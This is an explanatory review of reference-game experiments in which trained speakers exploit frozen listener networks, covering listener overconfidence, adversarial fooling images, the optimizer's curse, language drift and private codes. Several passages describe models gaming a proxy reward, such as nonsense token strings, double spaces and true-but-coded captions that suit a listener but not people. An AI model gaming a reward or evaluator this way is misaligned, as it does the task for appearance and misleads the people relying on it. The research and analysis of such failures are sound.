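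A second listener has its own random embeddings for the unfamiliar tokens. It might place the same string at (−2, 1), even if it represents the images the same way. The red circle then scores −1, the red square −3 and the blue circle 3, so this listener is 98% confident in the blue circle.

Another listener may not understand these strings. If its errors are unrelated to the training listener's, it will pick each of the three images equally often over many strings, and so find the target a third of the time. It may still be just as confident as the training listener. If it gives 99% probability to a random image and splits the rest equally between the other two, its average loss is about 3.5, compared with 1.10 for a listener that gives each image equal probability.

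### Fooling images and the limits of a search

Research on image classifiers gives independent evidence that a search can find such inputs. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a network go wrong, usually by slightly altering an ordinary image. The closest parallel to the speaker's messages comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), whose images did not need to resemble anything. The search made random changes to images and kept those that raised a classifier's confidence. Within 50 generations, a digit classifier was 99.99% confident that images looking nothing like digits were digits. The search used only the classifier's scores, so hiding a listener's internals does not make it safe.

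The search was much less effective against a classifier that had learned 1,000 classes from 1.3 million photographs. When Nguyen and colleagues changed pixels independently, the median confidence after 20,000 generations was 22%, although the images for 45 classes still reached 99%. When they evolved images from regular patterns, the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations. The same classifier could look fairly robust or easy to fool depending on how the search produced its candidates, so a speaker's failure to find exploitable messages doesn't show that none exist.

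A search that considers few candidates may never find a listener's worst errors. White and colleagues' sampling speaker compared only five captions for each game. Even if those captions had been random nonsense, and 2% of such strings worked on the listener, the chance that at least one of the five worked would have been about 10%. The captions actually came from a captioning model, so nonsense was much less likely to appear among them.

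*Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) reports a similar effect in a search for ways to transform training images. A quick test scored each candidate after one round of training, and a longer run then measured its actual performance. For one network on CIFAR-10, the quick score had almost no correlation with the final result (−0.024), and the brute-force search found the candidates with the highest average scores and the worst average results. Language models that proposed only 10 to 270 candidates avoided the problem. On house-number images, where the correlation was 0.756, candidates with high scores usually did well, so a powerful search is harmful only where the score predicts the final result poorly.

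Weakening the search can protect a speaker from finding messages that only one listener understands, but it also makes useful descriptions harder to find. White and colleagues' REINFORCE speaker failed to find useful descriptions on Colors.

### When two listeners make the same errors

The prediction that a second listener will find the target only a third of the time assumes that the second listener's errors are independent of the training listener's. If the second listener shares the training listener's reading of some fraction s of the nonsense strings and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/3. Sharing a tenth of the readings gives 40%, and sharing half gives 67%. Sharing all of them gives 100%, so a code that no person could read would pass a test with the second listener.

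Classifiers share some of their errors. Nguyen and colleagues found images that two networks both classified with at least 99.99% confidence, and others that fooled only the network they were evolved to fool. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found that a significant fraction of the directions in which changing an image misleads one model also mislead another.

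But networks agree less often on a particular wrong answer. Liu and colleagues altered photographs to mislead one of five networks. When they aimed for any wrong label, the other networks also misclassified most of the altered photographs, getting only 5% to 39% right. When Liu and colleagues aimed for a specific wrong label, the other networks almost never gave it. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) likewise reports an average transfer rate of 0.02 for chosen labels.

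A speaker's task resembles the harder of these two, since its message has to lead the listener to one particular image. It is therefore reasonable to treat listeners' errors on nonsense strings as approximately independent, although with three images in the game, a second listener has a one-in-three chance of being right by luck.

### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the highest of many estimates tends to pick out overestimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average before anyone chooses among them. In its simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so a person who chooses it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With ten options, the figure is 1.54, and it keeps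 growing, ever more slowly, as options are added. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives a limit of √(2 log N) for N options.

The problem shrinks but does not disappear when some options really are better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation of this case. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 they first reported.

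A listener can be unbiased and still be badly overconfident. Suppose a nonsense string is paired at random with one of the three images as its target. The listener's probabilities add up to one, so the target's probability averages exactly one third. An unrelated listener would also pick the target one third of the time, so the first listener's estimates are right on average before the speaker selects any strings. The speaker then keeps the strings for which the first listener gives the target a probability of 99%, but an unrelated listener would still pick the target only one third of the time.

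The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) points out in a post also called *The optimizer's curse* that the curse makes the estimate for the chosen option too optimistic, but that option may still be the best available. If the listener's errors were equally large for every message, the speaker might do well to send the highest-scoring one. The speaker chooses badly because the errors are much larger for nonsense than for English, so the highest scores come mostly from nonsense.

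*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the best score is overstated when a system tests several changes to itself on fresh examples and selects the top scorer. The expected overstatement is (1 − h²) times the winner's expected lead over the average score, where h² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. Nonsense strings have no real differences for another listener to detect, so h² is zero and the whole lead is an overstatement. h² is higher for ordinary descriptions because "the red circle" really is clearer than "the red shape".

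Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one expected before seeing it, giving less weight to less reliable estimates. Applying this to a listener would barely change its probabilities for familiar captions, but would lower a probability of 99% to one third when the string gives it no information about the target.

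## The experiment that traced the failure to listener overconfidence

The speaker in White and colleagues' 2020 study learned from one frozen listener, but separately trained listeners also understood it. All three researchers then worked with Rose Wang on a follow-up, published in November 2021 at a conference on natural language processing. They hoped to use GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as the speaker, so they first tested whether the method would work with its vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens. The method failed because only the training listener could interpret the resulting messages.

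### One game, two vocabularies

The games come from ShapeWorld, an artificial dataset of coloured shapes that White and colleagues also used. Each speaker and listener learned from 15,000 randomly generated games with one target and two distractors, and no speaker trained on the same games as a listener. Every listener reached at least 92% accuracy on new games with ordinary captions before Wang and colleagues froze it.

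In one condition, the speaker and listener had only the 15 tokens of the ShapeWorld vocabulary. In the other, they had all of GPT-2's tokens, but the listener learned from the same kind of captions, so almost none of those tokens appeared in its training data. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| | 15 tokens | About 51,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the training listener, training games | 99% | 98% |
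| Accuracy with the training listener, new games | 90% | 94% |
| Accuracy with held-out listeners, training games | 80% | 37% |
| Accuracy with held-out listeners, new games | 80% | 36% |
| Share of the speaker's tokens that belong to ShapeWorld | 100% | 1% |

The large-vocabulary speaker did slightly better than the small-vocabulary one on new games with its training listener. But held-out listeners found its target only 36% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

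The paper gives the standard error of that 36% as 0.06. The other errors in the row suggest a scale from 0 to 1, so this one would be 6 percentage points, too large to distinguish the result from guessing. Even if 36% were exact, a held-out listener could score that by interpreting only 4% of the messages as the training listener did and guessing on the rest (0.04 + 0.96/3 = 0.36).

The small vocabulary did not remove the problem entirely. Accuracy on new games fell from 90% with the training listener to 80% with held-out listeners, although all the listeners got at least 92% with ordinary captions. So a speaker can learn some conventions specific to its training listener even when every listener has learned all the words.

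The speaker with 51,000 tokens almost never used the words that describe the images. For a target the dataset describes as "red shape", it sent "suppressed suppressed Mix suppressed Pagan Mix Mix Pagan Mix". For a "gray shape", it sent "ESEESE FDAWHAT Macedichickarios Macedichick". The second message contains odd strings because GPT-2's vocabulary includes word fragments as well as whole words.

Wang and colleagues also measured how far the messages were from the correct captions in GloVe, a set of word embeddings that places words with similar uses close together. The average distance was 13.0 for the large-vocabulary speaker and 9.2 for the small-vocabulary one. The paper gives a margin of more than 3.6 on each figure, so this is much weaker evidence than the accuracy results.

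### How uncertain the listener was

Wang and colleagues suspected that the listener was overconfident about messages it had not been trained on. To check, they measured its entropy on three groups of messages, which differed in the share of their tokens that appear in ShapeWorld captions.

| Overlap | Source of the messages | Tokens from ShapeWorld | Ideal entropy, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
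| High | The dataset's own captions | 100% | Zero |
| Medium | A speaker trained against an ensemble of listeners | 51.6% | In between |
| Low | A speaker trained against a single listener | 0% | The maximum |

They plotted the results for three kinds of listener. The first was a single network. The second was an ensemble of 30 networks, whose probabilities they averaged. For the third, they ran one network 30 times with dropout, which switches off a random 10% of the network's units on each run, and averaged the results.

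The single listener had very low entropy on the low-overlap messages, where entropy should ideally be at its maximum. Dropout did not help, even at rates of 20% and 30%. The ensemble was closer to the ideal because it was more uncertain about these messages. Wang and colleagues concluded that the single listener was badly calibrated and that the speaker had exploited its overconfidence.

The sample messages may help explain why dropout made so little difference. The speaker trained against the dropout listener also used "suppressed", "Mix" and "Pagan" for the red target, and "FDA" and "Maced" for the gray one. Two speakers choosing independently among 51,000 tokens would almost never pick the same five.

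The most likely explanation is that the two training runs started with the same random numbers, in the listeners, the speakers or both. If the listeners started with the same embeddings, and the embeddings of unseen tokens hardly change in training, both listeners would interpret "Pagan" in much the same way. Dropout wouldn't change that, because every pass through the network uses the same embeddings.

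### Messages selected for confidence

The speaker that produced the low-overlap messages was rewarded in training for making a listener confident, so the messages are not a fair sample of nonsense. What the plot shows depends on whether the measurements came from that listener or another one.

If entropy was measured on the same listener the speaker trained with, a low value was almost guaranteed. The speaker's loss is small only when the listener assigns the target a high probability, and a probability of 98% limits the entropy to 0.11, out of a maximum of 1.10. A listener that was uncertain about almost all nonsense would produce the same low entropy if the speaker had found the exceptions.

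The result is much more informative if it came from a different listener, because the speaker had not adapted its messages to that listener. Low entropy would then suggest that listeners in general are confident about nonsense.

Whether "overconfident" is the right word also depends on which listener is used. At an average confidence of 98%, the calibration error on new games would be about 0.04 for the training listener but about 0.62 for a held-out one.

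Wang, White and colleagues (2021) do not specify which listener the plot shows. Their code instructions include commands for training the listeners and speakers but none for measuring entropy. The command for training a speaker against a single listener loads an ensemble of size one. This suggests that the single listener was the first member of the ensemble, and that the plot may show the same listener. If so, the low entropy was close to guaranteed.

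The accuracy figures establish part of the claim without the plot. The speaker reached 94% with messages made almost entirely of unfamiliar tokens, which would have been impossible if the training listener had spread its probability evenly whenever it received nonsense. The listener must therefore have favoured particular images for at least some meaningless strings. The plot was needed to show how common such strings are, but it cannot show this if the speaker chose the plotted strings for this listener.

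Researchers could test whether the listener is overconfident about nonsense in general, as Wang and colleagues believe, by sending it strings of tokens drawn uniformly from the full vocabulary and recording the whole distribution of entropies. If entropy were low for most strings, Wang and colleagues would be right.

Average entropy alone could mislead, because the speaker needs only a few strings on which the listener is overconfident. If entropy were 1.05 for 98% of random strings and 0.06 for the other 2%, the average would be 1.03, close to the ideal. A remedy that raised average entropy on random strings might therefore fail to stop the speaker from exploiting the listener.

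The ensemble allows another test that needs no new training. Its entropy can be high even if every listener in it is confident. If three listeners each give 98% to a different image and 1% to each of the others, their average is one third per image and the ensemble's entropy is 1.10, the same as if each listener were completely unsure. Measuring each listener's entropy separately on the low-overlap messages would distinguish these cases. Low entropy in listeners that the speaker never trained against would be good evidence of general overconfidence.

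### What overlap and entropy leave out

Besides overlap, the three groups of messages differ in repetition and in the listener that training optimized them for, because one group came from the dataset and the other two came from speakers with different training. A cleaner test would start from ordinary captions and replace one word at a time with a random token, turning "the red circle" into "the red Pagan" and then "the suppressed Pagan". Any change in entropy would then come from the unfamiliar words.

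Token overlap also does not show that a message is correct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that "red green shape" consists entirely of ShapeWorld words but describes a red shape poorly. "Blue circle" would also have complete overlap if the target were a red square. The paper uses the measure to detect a speaker that has abandoned the vocabulary of its captions, and it is useful for that, but it can't detect a speaker that has kept the words and changed their meanings.

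The paper does not report expected calibration error, and low entropy is not the same as overconfidence. A well-calibrated listener should reach the paper's ideal of zero entropy on captions only if it is always right. If a listener is right 92% of the time and gives its favoured image a probability of 92% on every caption, with the rest split equally among the other images, its entropy is 0.33. A listener with the same accuracy but zero entropy would be overconfident about ordinary English. Measuring calibration on nonsense strings would require pairing them with randomly chosen targets.

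### Vocabulary size or untrained words

Going from 15 tokens to 51,000 gave the speaker far more tokens to choose from, and almost all the new tokens were ones its listener had never seen in a caption. Because these two changes happened together, the experiment can't show which one caused the failure.

White and colleagues' earlier result with Colors, a dataset of descriptions by human players, suggests that the untrained words matter more than vocabulary size. Their speaker had about 1,400 words, nearly a hundred times as many as in ShapeWorld, and still reached 94% with a separately trained listener. All of these words came from the human data, so the listeners had some basis for interpreting them, though they may have seen the rarer ones only a few times.

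Differences in training complicate the comparison. White and colleagues stopped training when a second listener understood the speaker best, which guards directly against a private code. They also penalised the speaker for length. Either difference could have helped. The amount of data probably didn't, since their speaker learned from about 14,000 games, compared with 15,000 in the later study. A vocabulary of 1,400 words is also far smaller than one of 51,000, so the result leaves open whether a much larger vocabulary of trained words would cause trouble.

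Two more conditions, which Wang and colleagues did not try, would separate the explanations. The first would give a speaker the 15 familiar tokens and 15 untrained ones. If untrained words are the cause, held-out accuracy should fall well below 80% despite the tiny vocabulary. The second would keep all 51,000 tokens but use captions that give every token a meaning, with thousands of synonyms for "red". If vocabulary size alone is the cause, the speaker should still fail.

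Their remedy, training the speaker against an ensemble of listeners, does not isolate the cause either, because it both makes the listener less confident on nonsense messages and rewards only messages that work with many listeners.

### Later experiments with speakers that already know English

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the vocabulary experiment or the entropy measurements. Later studies have trained speakers against frozen listeners under other conditions, and several are relevant to the explanation.

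Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) ran the most comparable experiment in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*. One of their speakers was a captioning model built on GPT-2, so it had the same vocabulary as Wang and colleagues' failed speaker. They trained it against a single frozen listener, CLIP, which matches images with text, and the reward was again the logarithm of the target's probability. Training on Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images, took about 56,000 updates, slightly more than in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

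The captions remained readable. When CLIP had to pick the target out of 100 images from the same collection, its accuracy rose from 82.5% to 94.4%. CLIP was the listener used in training, but people also found the target more easily with the new captions than with the original model's or the human-written ones. For one image, the original caption was "digital art selected for the #", and the trained speaker wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars".

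So a speaker can use a vocabulary of this size and a single frozen listener, rather than an ensemble, without drifting into nonsense. But Dessì and colleagues' experiment differs from the 2021 one in at least three ways. Their speaker already wrote English captions, so it started far from the nonsense that a randomly initialised speaker produces. Their listener had learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts, which must have included a much wider range of words than ShapeWorld's captions. Their learning rate was 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻³ for Wang and colleagues' speaker, and a lower rate helps keep a model near its starting point. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences prevented the failure.

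*Know your audience* (Singh, Saxe and colleagues, 2022) also restricted the speaker. It froze the speaker's language model and trained only a small adapter connecting it to an image encoder. The speaker was rewarded for helping one listener find the target while a second listener failed. Scores from an independent language model showed little change in how English-like the captions were.

Fluent captions could still be unclear. In one experiment, the second listener saw photographs only in shades of grey, so the speaker could separate the two listeners by mentioning only colour. A caption that began as "person, a cyclist, is pictured in his new bike" became "a red and white". Both listeners ended up far less accurate than at the start, but Singh and colleagues rewarded the gap between them, which had grown. The speaker had found a weakness in the reward using only ordinary words.

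Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) moved the game from images to text in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*. Their speaker summarises a passage, and a frozen listener must answer a question using only the summary. They write that a fixed listener "largely prevents semantic drift", but that a speaker can still learn to exploit statistical anomalies in the listener. They cite 2020 work by Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues for that point, not the calibration account, and their own experiments don't measure the listener's calibration. The paper therefore supports the general warning about fixed listeners but doesn't test Wang and colleagues' explanation.

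The newest related experiments, from September 2026, give the clearest evidence that one frozen listener can be enough. Wright and Suhr rewarded three pretrained speakers only for getting a frozen listener to point at the target. Accuracy with a held-out model, Qwen, rose from 46% to 62% for Molmo, from 28% to 53% for LLaVA and from 32% to 43% for PaliGemma. Other rewards gave less consistent results across the three speakers.

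Some of Wright and Suhr's speakers still learned habits that suited the listener model better than human listeners. One speaker put double spaces in 53% of its messages, although the model it was trained from never did. Wright and Suhr suspect that the extra tokens gave the listener model more chances to find the target. The spaces sometimes split a word, which garbled the synthesised speech human listeners heard.

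Another speaker sent only coordinates in 0.78% of its messages. This habit doesn't fit the overconfidence account, because the listener had learned to read coordinates in its own training. Its confidence in them could be fully justified, and a perfectly calibrated listener would reward them just as much. The messages fail with people because people lack the listener's skill at reading coordinates.

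## Niche conventions and whether people can understand them

A speaker that sends strings of "suppressed", "Mix" and "Pagan" for a red shape is using a niche convention, a pairing of message and meaning that works with one listener. People make up private names too, and two friends may have a name for a restaurant that nobody else would recognise. But their names usually arise in a different way, and outsiders can often work out what they refer to.

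### What counts as a convention

David Lewis's 1969 account of convention is still arguably the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). It begins with coordination problems. Suppose two people don't mind whether they have dinner at Luigi's or Fabio's, as long as they eat together. If they have always met at Luigi's, each has a reason to go there again, because each expects the other to.

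The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's definition. A regular pattern of behaviour in a group is a convention if:

- everyone follows it
- everyone expects everyone else to follow it
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes
- everyone prefers that all follow it, provided that all but one already do
- everyone would prefer some other, incompatible pattern if all but one followed that instead.

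These facts must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

The definition does not require an agreement. David Hume's eighteenth-century example was two men in a rowing boat who fall into the same rhythm without promising anything. So using "Pagan" to help mean "red" could be a convention even though nobody agreed to it.

The code does not meet Lewis's definition because only the speaker adapts. Suppose one of the two diners eats at Luigi's every night, whatever the other does. The other diner has nothing to coordinate and only needs to find out where the first one eats. A frozen listener is like the first diner. Its response to "Pagan" was fixed before the speaker's training began, so the two networks could not have settled on a different meaning for the word. The networks also lack expectations about each other in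 Lewis's sense.

Some philosophers set weaker conditions for a convention than Lewis does. Tyler Burge argued in 1975 that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists. Burge requires only that the convention arose by historical accident and that the people could have learned a different one with similar effort. The trained speaker's code is accidental, since a listener with different random embeddings would have led to different strings. But the frozen listener never learned the code, so the code doesn't fit Burge's account well either. The term "niche convention" is looser and covers any pairing that works with few listeners.

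### The private names that people invent

In a 1964 experiment by Krauss and Weinheimer, pairs of people repeatedly described the same ambiguous shapes to each other. One description began as "upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and ended as "martini". Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called such arrangements conceptual pacts in a 1996 paper.

Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2017), in *Convention-formation in iterated reference games*, studied these pacts in 67 pairs of online players. In each of six rounds, one player described the same 12 tangrams, abstract figures built from simple geometric pieces, so that the other could put them in the right order. Descriptions averaged about 20 words in the first round and became much shorter. Players dropped 86% of words such as "the" and "a" but only 62% of nouns, so the remaining words tended to be the informative ones.

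To test whether the names were arbitrary and stable, Hawkins and colleagues measured the entropy of each pair's words, which is low when a pair keeps using the same few. They then shuffled messages among the pairs. Shuffling would have made no difference if all the pairs had settled on the same names, or if each pair had kept changing its names. The average entropy was 4.36 for the real pairs and between 4.88 and 4.91 after shuffling, so different pairs had settled on different names and kept them. *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (2019) likewise reports that, over time, descriptions became more alike within pairs and less alike between them.

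Hawkins and colleagues explain this with a model in which each player assumes that the other already knows what the words mean. Suppose the speaker tries "dancer" for one figure more or less at random, and the listener picks the right one. The speaker takes this as evidence that "dancer" is the listener's word for that figure, and the listener draws the same conclusion about the speaker. Both are then more likely to use the word that way in the next round, although neither knew its meaning at the start. *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations* (2020) reports an experiment in which people gradually carried the names they had formed with one partner over to later partners, and the whole network converged on shared names.

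Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, tested whether outsiders could understand such names. They showed 60 people transcripts from the first and last rounds of 40 earlier games and asked them to pick the right figure out of 12. The outsiders were right 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. In a second experiment, the odds of a correct answer were about a third lower for last-round descriptions than for first-round ones. Descriptions that resembled other groups' descriptions were easier to understand.

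Assuming these outsiders guessed at random whenever they didn't understand a description, they understood about 59% of the descriptions, compared with about 4% for the held-out listeners in Wang and colleagues' large-vocabulary experiment. "Dancer" may be an unusual name for a tangram, but it draws on a meaning that outsiders already know, whereas the held-out listeners had no earlier meaning of "Pagan" to draw on.

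Human pacts also extend to things the partners have not discussed. Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, asked 151 pairs of people to describe some tangrams separately, play a game with different ones, and then describe the first set again. Partners' descriptions of the first set became more similar, but by only 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical, and there was mixed evidence that repeatedly discussing similar figures caused the increase.

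The test with outsiders distinguishes a human pact from a trained speaker's code, but both can extend to new cases. The large-vocabulary speaker succeeded in 94% of new games with its training listener.

### Three kinds of drift

A speaker that starts with English can become harder for people to understand in several ways. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, compared speakers in games where the listener chose between two images, so chance accuracy was 50%. The images came from Abstract Scenes, a collection of 10,000 cartoon-like pictures. Each has about six human captions, and many of the captions are about two children called Mike and Jenny. In most of the experiments, the training listener learned alongside the speaker, so changes in either network could contribute to a private code.

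Lazaridou and colleagues describe three kinds of drift.

- **Structural drift** is a loss of grammar and fluency. One speaker's message began "it is camping camping" and went on repeating the word. Lazaridou and colleagues measured this drift by the probability that a separate language model gave to the message.
- **Semantic drift** is a change in what words mean. One speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree" when the tent was on the ground. They measured this by how probable the message was under a captioning model that could see the target, and by how many words it shared with the human captions.
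- **Pragmatic drift** is a mismatch between how a person interprets a message and how the speaker's training listener does. It is the hardest to measure, because it depends on what a person would make of the message in that particular game. As a rough guide, they subtracted people's success rate from the training listener's.

The most extreme drift came from a speaker trained from scratch with 100 symbols and no English. It reached 98% accuracy with its training listener on the harder pairs of images, the best result of any speaker. People scored 50% with the same messages, the same as guessing.

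### Whether limits on the speaker help people

The other speakers began with a captioning model that had learned from the human captions. Lazaridou and colleagues tried several ways of adding the listener's reward without losing the English:

- **Reward fine-tuning** adjusts the whole captioning model to raise the reward. One version adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's word probabilities.
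- **Multi-task learning** continues to train the model on human captions while also training it on the reward, with a weight that sets how much the captions count.
- **Reranking** freezes the captioning model. For each game, the model produces 20 captions, and a separate component learns from the reward which one to send.

They collected 400 human judgements for each speaker. The held-out listener in the table had learned separately from human captions.

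| Speaker | Training listener | Held-out listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 98% | not reported | 50% |
| Captioning model without any reward | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| Reward fine-tuning | 82% | 63% | 62% |
| Reward fine-tuning with the penalty | 79% | 77% | 69% |
| Multi-task learning, low weight on captions | 94% | 71% | 71% |
| Multi-task learning, high weight on captions | 90% | 69% | 69% |
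| Simpler reranker | 92% | 81% | 81% |
| Reranker with its own model of the listener | 83% | 84% | 86% |

Reward fine-tuning made the captions less useful to people. Human success fell from 78% without any reward to 62%, and the penalty raised it only to 69%. Multi-task learning also made the captions less useful to people. Of the speakers that wrote their own captions, only the reranker with its own model of the listener helped people significantly more than the original captioning model.

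That reranker works much like Andreas and Klein's speaker, which chose among sampled captions by predicting a listener's response. Andreas and Klein supplied the listener model, whereas this reranker learns its own from the reward. It also factors in how likely the captioning model was to produce each caption.

A stronger preference for ordinary language can make descriptions more fluent, but the results don't show that it always helps people identify the target. The penalty greatly improved the fine-tuned speaker's fluency scores, and human success rose by 7 points. A higher weight on captions in multi-task learning also improved fluency, but human success fell from 71% to 69%. Adding a preference for likely captions to the simpler reranker had a similar effect, with human success falling from 81% to 78%. With 400 judgements per speaker, these two small falls could be chance, but there is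 no sign of an improvement.

### Keeping words tied to what they describe

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, studied the gap between fluency and meaning with two translation networks. The first translated French into English, and the second translated that English into German. Both were first trained on human translations. Lee and colleagues then rewarded the first network according to the probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence, while continuing to train the second.

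The English sentence here has the same role as a speaker's message in a reference game. Translation makes drift easy to measure, because each French sentence has a correct English version to compare with. Lee and colleagues used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one.

They tested two additions to the reward. One was the log probability of the English sentence under a language model. The other, called visual grounding, used photographs that the French sentences described. A frozen network that matches sentences with images scored how well the English sentence fitted the right photograph. With both additions, the reward was

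R = log p(German | English) + β₁ log p(English) + β₂ log p(image | English)

where β₁ and β₂ set how much each addition counts. The table gives results for a language model trained on a general collection of text.

| Training | English quality (BLEU) | German quality (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reward | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Reward for the German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With visual grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
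| With the language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With both | 23.65 | 27.87 |

The reward for German cut the quality of the English by more than half, while the final German improved. The first network, which wrote the English, began using "punk" to mean "child", although no training example linked the two words. It used "punk" in 15 of the 35 sentences whose correct English version contained "child". The second network still translated "punk" into the German for "child", so the reward did not penalize the error.

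A language model can discourage broken grammar, but it does not ensure that a sentence matches the French. Lee and colleagues give the example of a speaker that says "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. Visual grounding addresses this, because that sentence would be a poor match for a picture of elephants. Lee and colleagues found no case of "punk" meaning "child" in the network trained with both a language model and visual grounding.

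Grounding alone restored little of the English score, raising it from 12.38 to 14.20. Lee and colleagues point out that BLEU mostly measures the form of a sentence, so it may miss some improvement in meaning. When the language model was already in use, grounding added about 2 points. Switching to a language model trained on photo captions added more, raising the score without grounding from 21.63 to 25.05. In this experiment, the language model's training text therefore mattered at least as much as the pictures.

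The additions also improved the German, so the first network had not needed to abandon English to do well at the task. Lee and colleagues suggest that the additions helped by leaving the network fewer kinds of message to search through.

### A private code made of true sentences

Even if every message is fluent and true, the speaker and listener can develop a private code. Lazaridou and colleagues showed this by making the simpler reranker choose only among the human captions of the target image, of which there were up to five. This restriction made structural and semantic drift impossible.

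They then varied how much of the two networks the reward could change.

| What the reward could change | Training listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| The reranker | 88% | 92% |
| The reranker and the speaker's vision | 92% | 90% |
| The reranker and both networks' vision | 96% | 88% |

The training listener could learn in every condition, but its visual network stayed fixed in the first two. When training could change both visual networks, the listener outscored people by 8 percentage points. In one game, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both images. A person could only guess, but the training listener picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the two networks had given the sentence an extra meaning, such as a yellow hat or a darker image.

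Such a code needs to carry very little information, because the listener only has to choose between two images. Suppose two captions, "Mike has a hat" and "Jenny is smiling", are both true of both images. The speaker could send the first when the target is the darker image and the second when it is the lighter one. A listener that had learned this rule would always be right, while a person who read the captions literally would be right half the time. Checking the captions for truth and grammar would not reveal the code.

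The code became stronger when the visual networks could change, plausibly because they could then learn to represent features like brightness more prominently. Lazaridou and colleagues did not identify which features the networks used.

If people guessed whenever a message relied on the code, and otherwise did as well as the training listener, then about one game in six relied on it (0.83 × 96% + 0.17 × 50% ≈ 88%). In the other games, the speaker still chose useful captions. People did better with this speaker than with human captions chosen at random, which gave them 81%.

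The fall in human success from 92% to 88% could be due to chance if each figure comes from 400 judgements, as in the main comparison. The gap between the training listener and people in the last row is too large to be due to chance.

### Why these limits do not repair the listener

A penalty for leaving ordinary language changes which messages the speaker is likely to send, but it leaves the listener's responses to them unchanged. The usual penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the speaker's probabilities have moved from those of its starting model. Let q(m) be the probability that the starting model produces message m, r(m) the reward, and β the weight on the penalty. The speaker with the best balance of reward and penalty sends each message with probability

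p(m) ∝ q(m) · exp( r(m) / β )

In Lazaridou and colleagues' games, the reward is 1 if the listener picks the target and −1 if it does not. If β is 0.5, a successful message becomes e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as an unsuccessful one that started with the same probability. So if the starting model produces nonsense once in a million messages, the trained speaker can produce it at most 55 times in a million, even if the listener always picks the target in response.

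This protection depends on the weight β. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 485 million, and the limit on nonsense disappears. A high β keeps the speaker close to its starting model, which also makes it slower to adopt useful descriptions that the starting model rarely produces.

The formula also explains why a penalty does little to reduce pragmatic drift. Suppose Mike has a yellow hat in the target image and a hat of another colour in the other image. "Mike has a yellow hat" would help a person pick the target, but "Mike has a hat" would not. If both messages are equally likely under the starting model and both lead the training listener to the target, the speaker will send them equally often, because nothing in the formula favours the one that helps a person.

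Reranking limits the search more directly. If the captioning model produces nonsense once in a million captions, at most 20 in a million pools of 20 captions will contain any. But a reranker can't send a good description that isn't in the pool. Lazaridou and colleagues expected this to be a serious problem with a general language model such as GPT-2, because few of its sentences would be about the images in the game.

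They also trained four of the speakers against a frozen listener that had learned from human captions.

| Speaker | Frozen training listener | People | People, when the listener had also been learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward fine-tuning with the penalty | 81% | 75% | 69% |
| Multi-task learning, low weight on captions | 80% | 68% | 71% |
| Simpler reranker | 93% | 86% | 81% |
| Reranker with its own model of the listener | 88% | 87% | 86% |

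Freezing the listener helped people in three of the four cases, but a gap remained. The simpler reranker did 7 points better with the frozen listener than with people. When a speaker sent human captions at random, people did better than this listener (81% to 72%), so they are not simply worse at the game. The speaker had therefore learned to favour captions that suited the listener more than they suited people, even though it could choose only from 20 captions written by a frozen model.

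The paper does not report how confident the listener was. Overconfidence could explain some of the remaining gap, but the listener could also have been reliably right because the captions contained cues that people missed.

### Captions that machines can use and people cannot

A speaker and listener can share such cues without training together. *Communication breakdown* (Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2022) tested an ordinary captioning model in a difficult game with ten images, all frames from the same video scene. The listener was a version of CLIP. The captioning model had no training on the listener's responses, and it wrote each caption without seeing the other frames.

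Over 1,872 games, CLIP found the right frame 27.9% of the time with the machine's captions and 17.4% with human ones, compared with 10% by chance. The human captions should have had an advantage, because their writers had seen the other frames and tried to distinguish the right one from them.

The researchers then gave people both kinds of caption in 1,044 of the games, chosen so that CLIP was right in exactly half of them with the machine's captions. This is why CLIP's accuracy with those captions is 50% in the table.

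| Who picked the image | With human captions | With machine captions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3% | 12.8% |
| CLIP | 16.3% | 50.0% |

People did only slightly better than chance with the machine's captions, although these were in recognisable English, such as "A picture of a kitchen with a bunch of televisions on it". CLIP could use the captions to distinguish neighbouring frames, even though they seemed too vague for that. When the game contained only the target and the two frames closest to it, CLIP scored 48.7%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

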